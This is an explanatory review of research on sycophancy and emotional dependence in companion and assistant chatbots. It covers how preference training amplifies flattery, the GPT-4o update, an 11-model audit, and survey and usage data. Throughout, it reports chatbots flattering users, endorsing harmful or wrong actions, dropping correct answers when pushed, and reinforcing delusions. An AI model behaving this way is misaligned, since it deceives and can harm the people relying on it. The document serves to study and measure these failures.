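# Flattery and dependence in AI chatbots used for company, emotional support and life advice

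## Chatbots as companions and advisers: the products and the questions

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in text or speech. Current chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to compose replies. People mostly ask chatbots for practical help, but many also turn to them for company, comfort, or advice about their own lives.

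A woman whose relationship is failing might describe the day's quarrel to a chatbot most nights, once her partner is asleep, and ask whether she was in the right and what she should do next. The chatbot answers in seconds, based entirely on her side of the story. Such use is not unusual. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance. Of those, 12% concerned relationships.

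Her habit raises three worries, any of which can come true without the others. She may get bad advice. Anthropic gives the example of a chatbot agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them (manipulating them into doubting their own memory) when it has heard only one side. She may become dependent, so that an evening without the conversation distresses her, even if every reply has been sensible. And she may stop ringing her sister, an example of what researchers call social displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with people.

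Chatbots also have real benefits. A chatbot may calm someone down when nobody else is awake, and some people told Claude they were using it because they could not reach or afford a professional. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, cite evidence of better mood and less loneliness in the short term, alongside reports of dependence and self-harm. They think the useful question is when, and for whom, a chatbot supports human relationships and when it replaces them.

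### Companion apps and general assistants

People use two kinds of chatbot for company, emotional support and life advice. A companion app offers an ongoing relationship with a simulated character. Replika gives each user a single companion to name and shape, while Character.AI has a huge cast of characters, many written by other users. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is meant for any task. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, writes that, unlike assistants, which are neutral, companion apps reply with empathy, have no particular task to finish, and are designed for a lasting bond. He counts 28 million active users for Character.AI and 2.5 million for Replika.

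People seem to form closer bonds with companion apps than with general assistants. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. But people also use general assistants for emotional support. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that this usually begins by accident. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is addressed to, gets a kind answer, and comes back the next time just to talk.

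Several features help to keep such a bond going. Memory lets a chatbot ask on Thursday about Monday's quarrel. A persona, a stable character with a name and a manner, gives the user someone in particular to return to. Some personas also have moods and troubles of their own. De Freitas thinks these matter a good deal because they appeal to the user's wish to look after somebody as well as the wish for comfort, though he offers this partly as a set of predictions for others to test. Chatbot behaviour that invites a bond is called relationship-seeking, and it includes claiming feelings, self-disclosure and showing investment in the user. Chatbots are also available when friends are asleep or preoccupied with their own troubles, and Shi and colleagues point out that confiding in friends risks embarrassment.

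In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to use text or voice versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. People whose version had an expressive voice used it for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for a neutral voice and 4.35 for text. But among people who spent the same amount of time on it, the voice groups were less emotionally dependent than the text group.

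### From ELIZA to today's assistants

People were already confiding in chatbots when the programs were very simple. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, released ELIZA, which matched patterns in what the user typed and reused the user's words in its replies. Given "I am unhappy", it could find the words after "I am" and ask how long the user had been unhappy. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Many early users believed it understood them, even when Weizenbaum explained how it worked, and the tendency to attribute a mind to a simple program became known as the ELIZA effect.

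For decades the technique changed little. A.L.I.C.E., which Richard Wallace released in 1995, still applied rules to the user's words. Statistical methods then made software better at handling varied, ordinary language, and voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa brought it into the home, mostly for errands. Replika appeared in 2017. Character.AI and ChatGPT followed in 2022, both running on large language models, which could converse fluently on any subject a user chose. Maurich Novelli and colleagues note that the early systems were mainly research prototypes, while today's are commercial products in a market that values engagement.

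### Sycophancy and what resembles it

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or good advice warrant. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who states that 18 minus 12 is 5. Accepting that answer is sycophantic agreement, while calling the user fantastic is sycophantic praise, even if the chatbot then gives the right answer.

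Quarrels between partners have no single correct answer, so researchers needed a broader concept of sycophancy than agreement with false factual claims. Social sycophancy is excessive affirmation of the user's actions, views or self-image. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot that answers "You did what's right for you". The reply flatters the user even though it literally disagrees with them. *ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier study of the same behaviour, uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of "face", the value people draw from their self-image. A chatbot can protect face by praising the user, or by being so indirect that it never raises anything uncomfortable.

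Cheng and colleagues measure part of this with the action endorsement rate, which is the share of replies that approve of what a user did or plans to do, counting only replies that clearly approve or disapprove. If 40 replies out of 100 approve, 20 disapprove and 40 do neither, the rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%. A high rate is not necessarily a fault, since many users have done nothing wrong, so the researchers compare it with human judgments of the same situations.

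*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions. Empathy, in people, means sharing or understanding another person's feeling. Chatbots produce the language of empathy, and researchers disagree about whether this counts as empathy. A persuader moves the listener towards the persuader's view, while a sycophantic reply moves towards the view the listener already had. Persuasion and sycophancy can still occur together, because a warm manner also makes a message more persuasive, according to research reviewed in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026).

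Tone is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is being sycophantic. Suppose the woman reads her partner's messages while he sleeps, finds a friendly exchange with a colleague, and asks the chatbot to confirm that he is cheating and that she was right to look. It might reply, "I'm so sorry, this sounds like a miserable few weeks. Those messages could mean several things, though, and he may be hurt that you read them." Or it might reply, "The messages establish infidelity. Reading them was justified." The first reply is warm without agreeing to anything it shouldn't. The second is sycophantic despite its cold tone, because it gives her the answers she wanted without good grounds.

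Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a test in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* that sorts the two replies correctly. A reply is sycophantic only if the user has signalled a belief, preference or self-image, the reply shifts towards that signal, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. Kindness alone and honest agreement don't meet the third condition. Applying the test still takes judgement. When three people used it on 48 examples, their agreement on the final verdict was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

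Experiments partly support separating a chatbot's tone from its content. Cheng and colleagues had 804 people imagine themselves in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or did not, in either a warm or a machine-like style. Whether the reply took their side affected how right they felt, but its style made no significant difference. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants perceived more sycophancy as replies became more validating, but perceived warmth stopped rising at the higher levels. But training a model to change its tone can also change its content. When Ibrahim and colleagues retrained five models to sound warmer, the models endorsed more of their users' false beliefs. Retraining three of the models to sound cold did not reduce accuracy to a comparable degree.

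Some researchers define sycophancy differently from Li and colleagues. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) built a questionnaire from people's ratings of chatbot conversations. It treats enthusiasm as a component of sycophancy, along with uncritical agreement and obsequiousness, so an eager but honest chatbot scores higher than a flat one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that other studies count endorsement of the user's conduct, or failure to question how the user framed the problem. Sycophancy rates from different studies are therefore seldom comparable.

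### Dependence, problematic use and frequent use

Emotional dependence means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. Problematic use is compulsive use that continues even though it damages other parts of life. Researchers measure both with questionnaires, but neither score is a diagnosis, and addiction has separate clinical criteria. Someone can have one without the other. For example, a user might badly miss a nightly conversation with the chatbot but still sleep, work and see friends. Another might scroll through replies until three in the morning without feeling any fondness for the chatbot.

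Frequent use is neither of these things. Someone who practices Spanish with a chatbot for an hour a day uses it a lot, but may only benefit. Fang and colleagues cite research on video games in which intensely involved players fared better than lonely players who played casually. Studies also define "heavy user" differently. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day.

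### What each kind of study can establish

In a model audit, researchers send a fixed set of messages to one or more chatbots and score the replies. Cheng and colleagues assembled 11,587 such messages and tested 11 models. An audit measures how often a model flatters and lets researchers compare models. Because no users take part, it cannot show that anyone believed the flattery. Its results also may not hold for the next version of the model.

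Usage records contain real users' conversations, but usually only the company holds them. They also don't show what happens outside the chat. Anthropic concedes that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would otherwise have asked. Researchers can fill some of that gap by surveying a representative sample of people about how often they use chatbots, why, and how lonely they are. But if frequent users are lonelier, a single survey cannot show whether chatbots made them lonely or they turned to chatbots because they were lonely.

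A randomised trial deals with that problem by assigning treatments at random. The groups then start out alike on average, so a later difference between them, beyond what chance would produce, is an effect of the treatment. This reasoning applies only to what the researchers randomised. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to voice or text, so the extra minutes in the voice groups are an effect of voice. But participants chose how long to chat, so the finding that those who chatted longer ended up lonelier is a correlation, as ambiguous as one from a survey. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot for comparison, and the researchers say that the season or the holidays might account for the fall.

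Longitudinal studies follow the same people over months or years and can show whether the heavy use or the loneliness came first. They provide stronger evidence than a one-time survey but weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, because another event, such as a break-up, can cause both. Case reports describe one patient or a handful in detail. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* cites case reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions and unsafe decisions about health. A good case report can show that something happens and suggest how, but not how often it happens or what would have happened to the patient without the chatbot.

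*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research across several fields, concludes with high confidence that human-like cues lead people to disclose more about themselves. It concludes with moderate confidence that structured therapy chatbots relieve depression or distress in the short term. It describes the evidence that companion apps provide lasting relief from loneliness as promising but unsettled. It also reports that dependence and displacement have been documented in some users, though stronger causal evidence is not yet available.

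### How to read the numbers

A percentage-point difference is one percentage subtracted from another. If wrong answers rise from 12 in 100 to 18 in 100, the increase is 6 percentage points, or 50%, because 6 is half of 12. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training raised errors by 7.43 points on average, an average relative increase of about 60% across their tasks. The two measures are easy to confuse. Their paper reports error rates 10 to 30 points higher, but Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), announcing the same study, described the result as "up to 30% less accurate". If a model starts with 60 right answers in 100, losing 30 points leaves 30 right, while losing 30% leaves 42.

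Changes in questionnaire scores can be compared with the standard deviation, which describes how widely people's scores spread around the average. At the start of the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness averaged 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.77. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, here between 1.45 and 2.99. A change of 0.08 points would be about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small even by a common rule of thumb that counts 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The two-thirds rule does not hold when most people score near one end of the scale. Emotional dependence in the same trial averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.73, so one standard deviation below the average is 0.72, less than the lowest possible score. Most participants had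 almost no dependence and a few had a good deal, so an average can hide the people one would worry about.

A standardised coefficient gives the number of standard deviations by which the outcome differs when the predictor is one standard deviation higher and the other measured factors stay equal. Suppose the coefficient linking daily chatbot time to loneliness were 0.10. People one standard deviation above average in time would then score about 0.08 points higher on that four-point loneliness scale. The coefficient alone doesn't show whether the time caused the loneliness, which has to be judged from the study's design. Many papers write coefficients as the Greek letter β whether they are standardised or not, so the units need checking. For example, the β of 2.07 that Cheng and colleagues report for how right people felt after a flattering reply is unstandardised, and means about two points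 on a seven-point scale.

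## Why chatbots flatter, and how often they do

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example requests paired with good replies, so that it answers questions instead of continuing a document. Preference training follows, adjusting the model towards answers that people, or models imitating people, rate more highly. Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, since people often like to hear that they are right. There is good evidence that it contributes, but recent studies also find a lot of flattery in models that haven't had preference training.

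### How preference training works

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for training a chatbot on people's preferences. Developers give the fine-tuned model a request and collect two answers, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which tends to give higher scores to the answers people picked. They then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those in its training data. The paper's proposed method has the same goal but adjusts the chatbot directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model.

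To turn choices into scores, developers often use the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has the score rA and answer B has the score rB, the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the difference between the scores matters. With equal scores each answer wins half the time. If A leads by 1 it wins 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2 it wins 88%.

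A second formula gives the behaviour of the chatbot once training has fully succeeded:

new chance of an answer = old chance × exp(r/β) / Z

Here r is the answer's score, and Z is the number that makes the chances add up to 1. The parameter β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the regression coefficients also called β. When β is small, the penalty is weak, and even small differences in score greatly change the chatbot's behaviour.

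### How a slight preference grows

Suppose someone asks whether they were right to skip a friend's wedding, and the model can either affirm the decision or question it. Before it is trained on raters' choices, the model gives each answer half the time. Raters pick the affirming answer 60% of the time, so under the Bradley-Terry formula its score is higher by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or 0.405. With β at 0.1, training makes the affirming answer exp(0.405/0.1), or about 57, times as likely as the other. The trained model therefore affirms the decision about 98% of the time, although raters preferred the questioning answer 40% of the time.

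The result depends heavily on β. If β were 1, the model would affirm 60% of the time, as the raters did. With β at 0.1, the model would affirm about 60% of the time even if raters picked the affirming answer only 51% of the time, and it would almost never affirm if they picked that answer 40% of the time.

This example simplifies by giving every affirming answer the same score and every questioning answer the same lower score. It also assumes that raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, and that training reaches the theoretical optimum. Real reward models learn from limited data and real training is less exact, so the 98% figure illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how any product will behave.

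In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the general case, also for an idealised training process. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the common name for preference training with a reward model. They prove that training increases agreement with a user's false belief exactly when agreeing answers have a larger average value of exp(r/β) than correcting ones. A model that hardly ever agrees with falsehoods before training has little agreement to amplify. In the wedding example, a model that started out affirming in 0.1% of answers would end up affirming in about 5%.

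Raters can also prefer flattery in most comparisons without making the model more sycophantic. Suppose a flattering answer beats each of nine ordinary corrections 60% of the time but loses to a tenth, excellent correction 99% of the time. In log-odds, the flattering answer scores 0.405 higher than each ordinary correction, or about 3.6 in total, but about 4.6 lower than the excellent one. The corrections therefore have the higher average score, and mild training reduces flattery.

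Shapira and colleagues then measured how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They used factual questions on which the user had either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others. Correction usually scored higher, but these questions had a right answer, which most personal dilemmas lack.

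### What people reward when they rate answers

The first broad evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants of that time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", an early Claude model wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. These models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the same tests.

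Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause of flattery in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which people had chosen the answer they preferred. They had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and calculated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness.

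By the arithmetic above, even a six-point edge, a 56% preference, could turn an even split into about 92%. But when the researchers used the preference model for Claude 2 to select answers and to guide training, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, perhaps because agreement was only one of several qualities that earned a high score.

More recent work suggests that raters are less fond of flattery than this history implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three datasets of human choices, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and considers whether the user deserved agreement. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Some of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a preference for agreement when the user is right.

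### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, conspicuously sycophantic. The release finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

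OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings signal.

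OpenAI's tests missed the problem for a related reason. The company had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but a trial that measures whether people like a chatbot can hardly detect a fault that makes them like it more. The results of its automated behaviour tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

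Feedback buttons may be especially likely to encourage flattery, because the user rating the reply also wanted a particular answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference training produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the request and rates the replies. A user with a mistaken belief will tend to rate a reply that shares the mistake as correct, whereas an independent rater might not. They have not tested this.

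Users' dislike of criticism can also influence developers more directly. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin's claim that developers deliberately trained chatbots to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

### Flattery before preference training

If preference training were the main cause, models should be much less sycophantic just before it than just after. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this with three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. The researchers tested whether each copy dropped correct answers under pressure and whether it echoed the user's opinions. They also ran ELEPHANT, the test of social sycophancy, on every copy.

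On ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 scored 53% after pretraining, 84% after supervised fine-tuning and 88% after preference training. SmolLM3 rose from 41% to 77%, then fell to 74%. Across all nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Social sycophancy rose by far the most during supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned to imitate example replies.

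This moves some of the responsibility from the people who rate answers to the developers who choose the examples. But preference training may still contribute. OpenAI says the example replies for its models come from humans or existing models. If an existing model learned to flatter from human ratings, a new model trained on its replies can pick up the habit before anyone rates the new model's answers. Yang and colleagues studied models with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on published data. Their findings may not apply to a large commercial product that keeps learning from its users' reactions.

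Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why earlier studies disagreed about the origin of sycophancy in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and found two behaviours with different origins. The first is deferring to a claim included in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every model did this after pretraining alone, and a professor's claim swayed the models more than an unreliable person's. The second is giving way when the user objects to an answer. Models rarely did this after pretraining alone, but every model with further training did.

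Yao and colleagues also measured a model's confidence in its answer by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the options before anyone made a suggestion. A model should give up an uncertain answer more readily than a confident one. But when the user's objection named an alternative, most of the further-trained models gave up both about equally often, which looks more like compliance than reconsideration.

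### Training for warmth

Companies also train chatbots to sound friendly, which can make them less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues found this effect when they retrained five models to sound warmer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the instructions for rewriting the training replies. They called for empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend, and required every factual detail to stay the same. If the rewriting followed these instructions, the replies changed mainly in tone, so mistakes added to the training examples are a less likely explanation for the drop in accuracy.

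The same instructions asked for replies that validated the user's feelings. Validating a feeling is different from endorsing a belief, but a model may not learn the difference. The experiments don't show that every warm chatbot is unreliable, since a developer could train a model on examples of kind disagreement.

### An audit of 11 models

Most of the tests described so far use questions with a correct answer. Cheng and colleagues instead tested how chatbots respond to what people have done or plan to do, using three sets of messages. The first contains 3,027 requests for personal advice. Each has a human reply for comparison, usually a top-voted comment on the discussion site Reddit. The second has 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had answered yes.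 The third has 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto paperwork.

For the advice requests, models endorsed users' actions on average more than twice as often as humans did. According to counts in the preprint, an earlier public version of the paper, humans approved in 39.1% of their clear verdicts, while the models' rates ranged from 77.2% to 94.3% and averaged 87.4%. The published paper describes the models' rate as "48% higher", but the counts show that the difference is 48 percentage points. A rate 48% higher than the human rate would be about 58%.

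The table gives the rates that Cheng and colleagues report in the preprint, with the number of clear verdicts in brackets.

| Source of replies | Approval, advice requests | Approval, harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.3% (1,272) | 70.7% (1,515) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 94.2% (910) | 70.0% (1,190) |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% (632) | 67.4% (1,382) |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.2% (931) | 59.1% (1,914) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.1% (862) | 57.0% (1,369) |
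| GPT-5 | 90.9% (1,305) | 56.6% (502) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90.3% (821) | 40.4% (1,432) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.6% (455) | 21.6% (1,298) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.6% (908) | 25.3% (2,312) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78.5% (703) | 28.9% (1,705) |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% (429) | 24.3% (1,454) |
| Humans | 39.1% (943) | no comparison |

These rates leave out most of the replies. The median number of clear verdicts was 885 out of 3,027, because many replies offered suggestions without judging what the person had done. The researchers excluded replies without a clear verdict because they were harder to label consistently. Two trained students who checked the labels agreed on 84% of the clear verdicts, but on only 49% of replies when they also had to tell implicit approval from neutrality.

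When all replies are counted, humans openly approved in about 12% and the average model in about 25%, though two models, Mistral 7B and Qwen, were no higher than humans. The difference in disapproval is larger. Humans openly disapproved in 19% of replies, and the average model in only 3%. Much of the 48-point gap therefore comes from how rarely chatbots tell people they are wrong. Each model also gave clear verdicts on different requests, so small differences between models in the table mean little.

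On the Reddit posts, models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The human rate is 0% only because the researchers selected posts in which the community had condemned the poster. The Decoder reports rates for individual models from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. In this test, the models could answer only with the forum's abbreviations for guilty or not guilty. When they could reply freely, they sided with the poster in 56% of the replies that gave a clear verdict.

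The 51% alone can't show whether the cause is flattery, poor moral judgement or standards more lenient than Reddit's, because random guessing would also absolve about half of these posters. Cheng and colleagues found similar results with judgements from paid online workers, so the finding doesn't depend on Reddit's voters alone. A stricter test is to tell a chatbot the same story from each side and see whether it absolves both parties. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls absolving both the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because the two verdicts contradict each other.

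Models approved of the harmful actions in 47% of clear verdicts. This test has no human comparison, and the messages are single sentences cut from longer posts, so a model couldn't know the circumstances. Some are fairly mild, such as a plan to make someone wait for a video call without explanation. Still, when the two students checked a sample, one judged 85% of the sentences harmful to affirm and the other 97%. Qwen had the lowest approval rate on this test but the highest on the Reddit posts, so a model's result on one test doesn't reliably predict its result on another.

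### Long conversations, crises and newer models

People who confide in a chatbot rarely stop after one message. Yao and colleagues cite research in which repeated objections over many turns led models to abandon more of their correct answers. Cheng and colleagues took about 800 eight-round conversations about personal conflicts from one of their experiments and had GPT-4o and GPT-5 write the next reply at each point. Both endorsed the user's actions about as often as a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side. But neither model had written the earlier replies, so the test doesn't show how a conversation held entirely with either one would have gone.

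Approval rates are a poor measure of how well a chatbot responds to someone in crisis. A reply can disapprove of self-harm and still fail to direct the person to help. The 47% average for harmful-action statements also combines 770 statements about self-harm with others about lies, rudeness and unpaid rent. Delusions need a different kind of test because a chatbot may reinforce a false belief gradually. The SpiralBench benchmark tests for both delusion reinforcement and sycophancy, and researchers have adapted it for 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* identifies a complication for all such audits. Researchers often send messages through a programming interface, whereas most people use apps, which companies commonly tune for warmth and rapport.

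It is unclear whether chatbots have become less sycophantic. The audit by Cheng and colleagues includes older and newer models from the same companies, and the results are mixed. GPT-5 openly approved of harmful actions in about 4% of all its replies, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But on ordinary requests for advice, it openly approved in 39% of replies, about twice as often as GPT-4o. On both sets of messages, Meta's Llama 4 Scout openly approved about as often as the older Llama 3.3 70B, and the newer Mistral model did so more often than the older, smaller one. Testing ended in August 2025, and companies have released newer models since. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would test for sycophancy before each release, but that doesn't show that the rate has fallen.

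## Surveys and usage records: how many people rely on chatbots, and who they are

A nationally representative survey found that around 25% of American chatbot users have turned to AI for emotional support, but company reports suggest that only about 3% of conversations with ChatGPT and Claude involve it. Shi and colleagues take both figures as signs that the habit is mainstream. The figures are compatible because the survey counted people who had ever used AI this way, while the companies counted conversations.

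Suppose 100 people each have 200 conversations a year with a chatbot, 20,000 in all. Twenty of them seek comfort in ten conversations each, and another five do so in 80 each. A survey would find that 25% of the group had used the chatbot for support. The company's records would show 600 such conversations out of 20,000, or 3%. Neither percentage would show that five people had two-thirds of those 600 conversations.

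### What people say in surveys

Surveys are more informative when they ask how often people seek support. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census, taken before a trial of relationship-seeking chatbots. In the past year 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general assistants (68%, presumably of those who had sought support), and 5% used a product designed for companionship. All the participants had agreed to join the month-long trial, so they may have been keener on chatbots than other adults.

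Younger people were more likely to have sought support from AI. The odds fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 30-year-old's odds were about 1.5 times a 50-year-old's. Frequent AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought support from it. This fits Shi and colleagues' argument that emotional use often grows out of ordinary tasks. They add that lonely people are overrepresented among those who seek support from AI, but that such use is spread widely across the population.

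Most American teenagers use chatbots, but far fewer use them for emotional support. The Pew Research Center found that 64% of 13- to 17-year-olds used chatbots and that 16% did so several times a day or almost constantly (reported in Gizmodo, *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots*). A Pew report from February 2026 found that 54% used AI for help with schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice (reported in Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*).

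Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of technology, surveyed teenagers about AI companions in 2025. Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* reports that 72% had tried one at least once. That figure doesn't show how many teenagers rely on companions, because it includes those who tried one once out of curiosity. Only 12% used them for emotional or mental health support, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*.

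More recent surveys include younger children. In June 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) reported that 86% of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 used AI of some kind, nearly a quarter of them every day. In October, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported, using Common Sense Media's data, that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, and that nearly three-quarters of children had done so by age 13. Two days earlier, *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) had reported that four in five teenagers used chatbots for schoolwork and emotional support. That figure combines the two uses, so we can't tell from it how many teenagers sought emotional support.

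Surveys also disagree about how many young people use chatbots for mental health advice. In a nationally representative American survey, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had done so in 2025, up from 13.1% in an earlier survey, according to Awesome Capital's *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026). Of those asked about this use, 63.3% had not discussed it with anyone, so their parents and doctors may not know about it. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) gives a lower figure, 12%, for young people who said they were struggling with their mental health, though one would expect that group to seek help more often than young people in general. The surveys probably differ in wording and samples, and a gap of a few points between them means little.

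### What the companies' records show

Companies can study what users type without relying on their memory or candour. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used 25 automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, without any human reading them. Each classifier is a language model that answers one question, such as whether the user is seeking support or whether the chatbot has used a pet name. Classifiers for loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, dependence and problematic use ran first, and narrower ones ran only when a related broad classifier returned a yes.

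Most of the conversations contained no emotional cues. In a separate sample of 398,707, most cues appeared between 3 and 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. Users chose how to talk, and someone who wants to discuss a bad day may prefer to speak, so this difference doesn't show that voice makes people emotional.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations were personal exchanges with Claude for emotional or psychological reasons. Most of these involved advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together accounted for less than 0.5% of the total. The study left out people writing stories or fictional dialogue, and it counted roleplay only if the user had sent at least four messages. Anthropic also trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, so the low rate is weak evidence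 about apps that offer it.

Estimates also depend on how researchers classify conversations. OpenAI found that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships or personal reflection, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. When OpenAI sorted use by purpose instead of topic, roughly a tenth was "expressing", which includes sharing a feeling without wanting anything done about it. For example, a complaint about a manager might count as work when sorted by topic but as expressing when sorted by purpose.

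Anthropic's 2026 figure of 6% for personal guidance is about twice its figure for emotional use, partly because it includes practical decisions made by people who weren't upset. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of the guidance conversations, careers for 26% and personal finance for 11%. Anthropic also filtered the sample for unique users, so someone who asked for guidance every night didn't count more than someone who asked once.

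The same study measured how often Claude flattered people who wanted guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users challenged Claude more often on relationships than on other subjects, and sycophancy was twice as common in conversations where users challenged Claude (18%, compared with 9%). These rates aren't comparable with those from the audit by Cheng and colleagues. The classifier was itself a Claude model, although staff checked a small number of its results by hand.

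### Conversations that could mislead

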